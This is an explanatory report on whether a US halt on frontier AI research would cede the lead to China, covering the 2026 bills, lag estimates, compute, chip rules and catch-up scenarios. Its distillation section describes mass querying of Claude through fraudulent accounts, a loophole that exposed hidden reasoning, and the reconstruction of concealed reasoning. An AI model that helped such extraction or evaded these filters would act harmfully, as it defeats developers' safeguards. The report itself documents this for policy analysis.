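# Would a national halt on AI research hand the lead to authoritarian states and drive research abroad?

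## What is a national halt on AI research, and why might it help a rival?

A national halt on AI research is one country's legal ban on work to make artificial intelligence more capable. Supporters say that companies are building systems they do not fully understand and cannot reliably control, and that governments need time to write rules before the next generation arrives. The most common objection is that if the United States stops and China does not, China will take the lead, and American researchers, companies and computing resources will move to places where the work continues.

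For some years, the debate over halting AI research was mostly about open letters, until members of Congress introduced two bills in 2026 that would stop part of the American AI industry from growing.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. It takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Regulators can count compute in operations (single steps of arithmetic), so they often use it to decide which models a rule covers. A country's lead is the number of months by which its best models precede another country's models of equal capability.

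A halt stops the training or research that would produce more capable frontier models, for a fixed or open-ended period. Pacing only slows the growth of frontier capabilities. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly and expects progress to seem fast even so. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this far too little in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon braking from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop.

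A unilateral restriction binds one country regardless of what others do. A conditional restriction takes effect only if others restrict themselves too. A coordinated restriction is one that several countries adopt by agreement. Much of the apparent support for a pause is conditional. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei said that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both statements appear in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that would stop AI data center construction in the United States whether or not other countries did the same.

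### Four measures that go by the name of a pause

Neither bill would ban all AI research, although the phrase "halt AI research" suggests it. A total ban would reach university laboratories, medical software and small models that run on a single computer. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote the stricter bill with Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. He said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

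Casar and Sanders want to stop frontier training. Their bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new cabinet secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that they had not yet released. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress for a federal testing programme set the threshold at 10²⁶, so a model trained with half that amount would be an advanced system under the Casar and Sanders bill but not under the testing bill.

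A cap on compute limits the machines and lets developers decide what to run on them. The data-centre bill is a rough version of such a cap. Existing sites could keep running but nobody could expand them, so the country's total AI computing power would stay about the same. A company could still train a larger model on its existing chips by using more of them for that model or by training for longer.

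Under a release delay, the developer has already trained the model and can use it in-house, perhaps to help build the next one, while regulators test it. The developer loses sales during the delay. The delay may even protect its lead, since rivals cannot learn from a model they cannot access, but it does little to prevent accidents inside the laboratory. Anthropic's own experiment targets in-house use instead, with a 14-day wait before the company applies a new frontier model to research on better ones. An objection to halting frontier training may therefore not apply to a release delay.

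### The bills and where they stand

Sanders introduced the data-centre bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. It would impose a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way, until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and protections covering electricity bills, the environment and local consent. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly by law. The bill's definition of an AI data centre covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling.

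Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass, and a week later Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) found little support for it. The midterm elections in November strengthened the sponsors' position. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Two weeks after the elections, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, as the Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

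The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which the House bill defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the words "match or exceed", which would also have covered systems that only equal people. The act would also pause frontier training until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, which could take months or years. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen.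 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill and that its penalties run up to 20 years in prison.

Neither bill has become law. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, which only a president can formally declare. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders's superintelligence bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will then decide which bills get a vote, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of models before release. A halt in 2027 is possible but looks unlikely.

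### The objection as five claims

People usually state the objection in one breath. It contains five claims:

1. The country that halts stops gaining.
2. Its rivals carry on.
3. They can overtake it before the halt ends.
4. People and computing move to those rivals or to third countries.
5. A rival's lead is worse than the danger that the halt reduces.

Any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, the halting country might keep making progress. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model (the first and most expensive stage of building it) by at least six weeks. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A national halt with a compute threshold would leave a similar gap, because developers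 could keep looking for better methods with models below the threshold and have them ready when the halt ended.

Whether rivals continue their AI research depends partly on their own decisions and partly on what they can buy, which the data-centre bill would restrict. It would bar exports of chips for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to provide for approval before release and for sharing the gains with workers, so the ban would probably cover nearly every country at first, including allies. It would also make it harder to move computing abroad, because a company that wanted to build in the Gulf instead of Texas could not ship American chips there. The ban would not stop researchers from moving abroad.

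Whether a rival overtakes a country that halts its research depends at first on how long the halt lasts compared with the country's lead. Suppose the country leads by nine months and stops for six. A rival that keeps up its old pace is still three months behind when the halt ends. If the halt lasts a year, the rival finishes three months ahead. But the rival's pace may change. It may slow down during the halt, because followers learn from the leader's newly released models, methods and products. It could also speed up if the leader's engineers come to work for it. An open-ended halt like the one in the superintelligence bill is harder to defend against this concern than one with an end date, because nobody can compare its length with the lead.

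Relocation can do damage even if no rival overtakes the halting country. If a laboratory moves from California to a friendly country, its work poses the same risks but is no longer subject to the law meant to reduce them. The halting country loses jobs and expertise for little benefit.

The last claim differs from the first four because it weighs one harm against another. Someone could accept the first four and still favour a halt because they think an AI system beyond anyone's control would be as bad for Americans if they built it themselves as if a rival did. Someone else could doubt that China would overtake the United States and still oppose a halt because they consider even a small chance of a lasting authoritarian lead too great a risk. Settling the question requires knowing how much a halt would lower the chance of disaster, how much it would raise the chance of a rival taking the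 lead, and how bad each outcome would be.

### Why it matters who halts

All this assumes that the country leads in AI. If it does, a halt delays the next advance in capability, because the most capable models remain the existing ones until a follower surpasses them. The delay gives everyone more time, but it also lets the follower narrow the gap just by continuing its current work.

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. If one of them halts research, the frontier keeps moving and the effects fall mainly on that country. Its start-ups and doctoral students may leave, and it has less say in how others build the technology. For these countries, the main concern is losing people, since the fear of handing the lead to an authoritarian state hardly applies. A halt by the country in second place would lengthen the leader's lead. The debate about overtaking is therefore in practice about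 the United States, whose president insists that it is ahead "by a lot".

### From the 2023 letter to Speaker Johnson

In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Critics doubted that anyone could arrange such a coordinated pause. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in April that he opposed a six-month pause because it would benefit China, and Bill Gates asked whether every country would agree to stop.

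The laboratories did not stop, and the proposals grew more ambitious. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, later joined a call to prohibit superintelligence, with no end date, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported it. Critics also extended their objection from pauses on training to pauses on data-centre construction. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their data-centre proposal in March 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum likened a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

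By the autumn, the Republican leadership was also arguing that a halt would help China. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson telling reporters on 15 September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because "we will lose our edge to China". He added that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. But if every American developer chose to slow down, China would gain as much ground as it would from a law with the same effect, so part of Johnson's objection must be to compulsion. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. His reported answer was that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments, which is a fair point about regulation but doesn't address the concern about China.

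*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, includes interviews with Chinese analysts who said that Americans on both sides of the dispute wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. A commentary in the Indian newspaper *Mint* argued similarly that even if the United States and China managed to begin a pause, it would not last, because each fears falling behind the other.

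In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American work would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the country could manage without losing. Lifland thus sees a halt as a way to get China to stop, whereas Johnson thinks it would help China. But Lifland doesn't think the United States could pause alone for long, because making the risk very small would, he argues, take many years of slowdown, and the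 American lead over China is nowhere near that long.

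## How far behind are Chinese developers, and how much do they depend on American ones?

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because people test different abilities and partly because they convert gaps in ability into time differently. It is harder to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be without American models to learn from. The best-known estimate is a little over a year.

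### Measuring a lead in months

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch counts the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months, with a low of four months and a high of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

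Those figures end in December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable proxy for comparing the two countries. Since January, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, and by 8 points on the index.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, uses the term "backward-looking gap" for how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. That gap is four months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. A rough forecast can assume that the follower improves as fast as the best models have since September 2024, which is about 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would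 need about seven months to gain 8 points. The two gaps probably differ because the leading models improved unusually fast in early 2026. The forward-looking gap matters more for a halt, because a rival would be trying to reach a level that had stopped rising.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier. The researchers also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, a model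 almost seven months older.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It has only a few network simulations and considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also warns against applying the result to abilities other than hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April 2026, were among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and the results don't show how soon open-weight models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

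The highest recent estimate puts the lag at up to nine months. It comes from a late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which projects the figure from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months by allowing for new American restrictions, but doesn't explain how it reached the higher number. The article also cites an Epoch comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. That is a wide gap, but Artificial Analysis recently changed its method, so older scores are a poor guide to how many months it represents.

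All these measures rely on release dates, which probably make the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models in-house for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, its writer's personal estimate, to Epoch's average of seven. Adding two months to Epoch's figures of four and seven gives a lead of roughly six to nine months for general ability.

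### Why the United States is ahead

American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk. Some American technology companies each have a larger stock of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. More chips let a developer train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers.

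Compute matters more now that developers have used up most of the text on the internet. They rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating all those attempts takes a lot of compute. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

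China has trouble closing the gap because it cannot make enough good chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of very fast memory. China makes too little of it, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16% of the AI chips it made in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

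Chinese developers also have less money than American ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) hold back Chinese laboratories, but so does limited capital, especially at start-ups. Lifting the controls would therefore not bring them level with American companies.

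### The IFP estimate

With 16 times the compute, the United States might be expected to lead by more than six or seven months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to work out why it does not. ChinaTalk gives the steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
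2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese laboratories. IFP bases this on the little evidence there is, including experiments by DeepSeek.
4. The remaining lead is about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

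The second step converts compute into months of progress. A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months therefore equals about two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The close match with Epoch's figure offers limited reassurance because it depends on which measure of the lead one uses. Chinese developers have recovered only four of the 13 months if the lead is nine months once unreleased models are counted, but nine if the lead is four months, as in Epoch's figures for 2026. The calculation also attributes none of the recovered time to Chinese engineers' own inventions or to other ways of learning from American companies.

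The first two steps are uncertain too. The 16-to-1 ratio covers all of the companies' AI compute, and the American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month. The American advantage in compute for research may therefore be smaller than 16 to 1. The past relationship between compute and capability also comes largely from years when developers spent most of their compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Nobody knows whether a doubling of compute is worth the same number of months now that so much of it goes to reinforcement learning.

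The evidence on distillation is weaker still. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that a weak model can learn a great deal from a strong one, but the strong model was DeepSeek's own, not an American one, and the gap between the two was large. Chinese companies' best models are already close to the American models they copy, so the companies probably have less to gain.

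Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives an estimate similar to IFP's. He told the Hindustan Times that the Chinese lag, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months when other kinds of borrowing are included, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without any borrowing. These estimates rely on much of the same thin evidence, so their agreement does little to confirm them.

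### How Chinese developers learn from American ones

Fast-following means keeping close to the leader by learning from its models, methods, data and products. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where one rider follows close behind another to save energy.

#### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Many companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

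Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million, mostly on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software with little help. Anthropic later told the Senate that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September it had raised Alibaba's count to more than 151 million in three months and put the total for five Chinese companies at over 180 million in five months.

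Anthropic has an interest in reporting large numbers, because it wants the American government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation. The numbers also measure what Chinese companies collected, which may be much more than they found useful. But there is other evidence of distillation. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same accusation in an April White House memo, described in The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. China has rejected the claims, and an article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* defended distillation as a legitimate technical practice.

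Several people who accept that distillation happens think it matters less than Anthropic suggests. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory can improve quickly in an area where it has no training process of its own, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress or that cutting them off would slow it much. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

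ByteDance's experience suggests that distillation is worth a good deal to a Chinese company. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, but thought imitation would never let it truly surpass the Americans. The evidence is far from conclusive, because ByteDance had already banned distillation of closed models in 2023, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. The newsletter also mentions a report that Zhang wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

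#### Published methods and second-hand data

Chinese developers can learn a lot without using an American model. Researchers talk to each other, change employers and rebuild methods from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Several other laboratories soon built their own reasoning models. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make a competitor seriously pursue it. Outside language models, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

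Waiting also makes training cheaper. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. Months later, the suppliers often sell the same products more widely and for far less. A laboratory that waits can spend the savings on something else. ChinaTalk uses a hypothetical 90% discount as an example but gives no actual prices, so it is hard to say how many months this advantage is worth.

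#### Theft

A spy could steal a research secret or a model's trained parameters. A rival with the parameters would have the model itself and wouldn't need to imitate it. ChinaTalk lists theft among the ways Chinese companies can follow American ones but doesn't estimate how much they gain from it.

#### Chips

American chips help China in a different way, by adding to its compute, which lowers the starting ratio of 16 to 1 in IFP's calculation. Without them the ratio would be much higher. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027.

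Chinese companies buy some American chips legally. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top AI chips, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off to protect China's own chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the limits in the export rules. Smugglers supplied other chips. One network relabeled top Nvidia AI chips with an invented brand name and smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth.

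Renting is Chinese developers' largest source of American computing power. Until November 2026 American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

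### What China has of its own

The opposing view is that China has enough talent, energy and ingenuity to keep up without American help. Its engineers have a good record of getting strong results from limited resources. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it had spent $6 million training a model that rivaled the best American ones, when American companies were spending tens of millions. It also invented multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs.

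If Chinese developers are more efficient, IFP has credited distillation with months of progress that they made themselves. ChinaTalk finds this unlikely and cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason for laboratories with few chips to discover better methods faster than laboratories with many. American laboratories can run more experiments, and they can adopt Chinese discoveries because DeepSeek and others publish much of their work, so a new Chinese method may not narrow the gap for long. This argument is persuasive about the long run but weaker about any particular year, because a laboratory short of chips has more reason to look for more efficient methods.

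Recent Chinese models have impressed American experts. Kimi K3 topped the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a widely followed ranking, within hours of its launch in the summer of 2026, the first Chinese model to do so. Alibaba said that its Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. NDTV reported that some observers thought Chinese companies were no longer just copying, and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, took the releases as proof that the United States must not slow down with excessive regulation. But the leaderboard measures only coding, and Alibaba was judging its own model. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 found the wide gap in hacking ability mentioned earlier.

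Moonshot also had trouble running Kimi K3. Less than two days after the launch, demand had nearly used up its computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers while it added chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that an earlier model, Kimi K2, was so slow after its 2025 launch that users complained and Moonshot publicly acknowledged the problem. A company can thus build a model close to the frontier and still lack the compute to serve customers while training the next one.

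Chinese chips are improving but remain well behind American ones. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform at least 35 quadrillion. The Huawei chip has half as much memory and moves data in and out of it about a fifth as fast. China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could produce enough. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek is moving its programs to Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years and to use Chinese ones, at extra cost, when they cannot get Western ones.

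China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that this cannot make up for a shortage of chips and memory. Industry already uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and AI developers can't use more power without chips to run on it. If China learned to mass-produce good chips, its electricity would be a much bigger advantage.

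China also has plenty of talented researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, though many of them work in the United States. But Qian points out that Chinese laboratories are small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Researchers with few chips also cannot test as many ideas.

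She also doubts that China's size and surveillance give it better data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and the country's big platforms keep their content from outsiders, including other Chinese companies. Developers in both countries therefore pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. The later stages of training need specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is much less developed than the American one.

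### What changed in the autumn of 2026

#### Defences against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to copy. Both now hide the full reasoning behind an answer and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. They also closed a loophole, discovered in August, that had let Chinese companies see the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for requests even when Claude detects attempted distillation and refuses to answer. The company estimates that the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90–99% and that the measures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI said that its own testers once recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

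These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), such purchases are hard to stop because the original accounts may be legitimate. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training other models on these reconstructions greatly improved them.

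Coding ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and the steps Claude takes, such as editing a file or running a test. A Chinese company can record all this, check which programs work and train on those without seeing Claude's reasoning. Coding is also where Chinese developers seem to have borrowed most and where they are closest to the Americans. Coding matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software work, so a model that codes well can help build its successor.

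Better defences would lengthen the American lead, but they would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress. A company that has already lost access to American models would be hurt less if the United States stopped making new ones. Some Chinese executives would welcome the push towards independence, and the Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret it.

#### The November chip rule

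The American government also acted on rented chips. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.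 That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineers with the suitcases had rented about 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight to a server.

The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by spreading its work over several connected sites. A data centre also needs permission to start renting chips that are already abroad to a Chinese company above the limit. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to tell them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any prohibited use, as explained in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence regardless of the customer, unless the recipient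 has its headquarters in the United States and reports every month. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The rule may face a court challenge. BIS used to say that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

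There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. By late November Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centres in the region had spare capacity. Washington's earlier threat to restrict shipments to Malaysia had also worked. The Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, counted from the rule's effective date, which BIS expected to be 19 November. Many can therefore continue until mid-February 2027, and models trained on chips they rent out now may appear even later.

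## How long could the United States stop before it lost the lead?

The United States would probably lose its lead in AI within seven to 14 months of a complete halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that it would take about a year. The timing depends mainly on how much Chinese developers would slow down without new American models to learn from. Milder restrictions would reduce the lead more slowly, and delaying the release of finished models might not reduce it at all.

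### A worked example

Suppose the United States leads by seven months, the average since 2023 according to Epoch AI, and all American developers stop improving their models on the same day. The figures below are simple arithmetic based on assumed speeds, not published forecasts. A month of progress means what developers achieve in a month at today's speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Who leads after 12 months | Who leads after 24 months |
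|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Unchanged | China by 5 months | China by 17 months |
| Stopped | Unchanged until level, then half | China by 2.5 months | China by 8.5 months |
| Stopped | Half from the start | United States by 1 month | China by 5 months |
| Half | Unchanged | United States by 1 month | China by 5 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | United States by 4 months | United States by 1 month |

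Chinese developers would catch up in the seventh month of a halt if they kept their present speed until then. After that they would pull ahead, but at half that speed. This case assumes that they can keep learning from the American models already on sale, which would remain available during a halt, and that they have nothing left to copy once they catch up.

If rivals slow to half speed as soon as the United States stops, they gain only six months in a year and catch up in month 14. This assumes that they need a steady supply of new American models and methods, because they soon learn most of what they can from the old ones.

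The United States would also keep a month of its lead after a year if it halved its speed and China did not slow down, because American developers would still make six months of progress. If China slowed to three-quarters of its present speed, the United States could stay at half speed for two years and still be ahead.

If the United States halted completely, the time China would need to catch up equals the US lead divided by China's speed, as a fraction of full speed. A four-month lead would last four months if China worked at full speed, and a nine-month lead would last 18 months if China worked at half speed. Recent estimates of the lead cover the whole range from four to nine months, so uncertainty about China's speed matters about as much as uncertainty about the lead.

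### How much would Chinese developers slow down?

The half-speed figure for Chinese developers during an American halt is a guess, but two estimates roughly support it. AI Futures Project thinks that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted, which implies that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, instead of about seven, which suggests that roughly half their ability to keep up comes from that help. But both estimates rely on the thin evidence about distillation.

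The Chinese company Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed source blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. An American halt would not cause that slowdown, because it would not take away Moonshot's chips.

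Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly hurts post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so it delays interim releases. Losing computing power hurts the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. An American halt would deprive Chinese developers of new outputs to copy but would not affect their pre-training, so their interim updates would probably suffer first.

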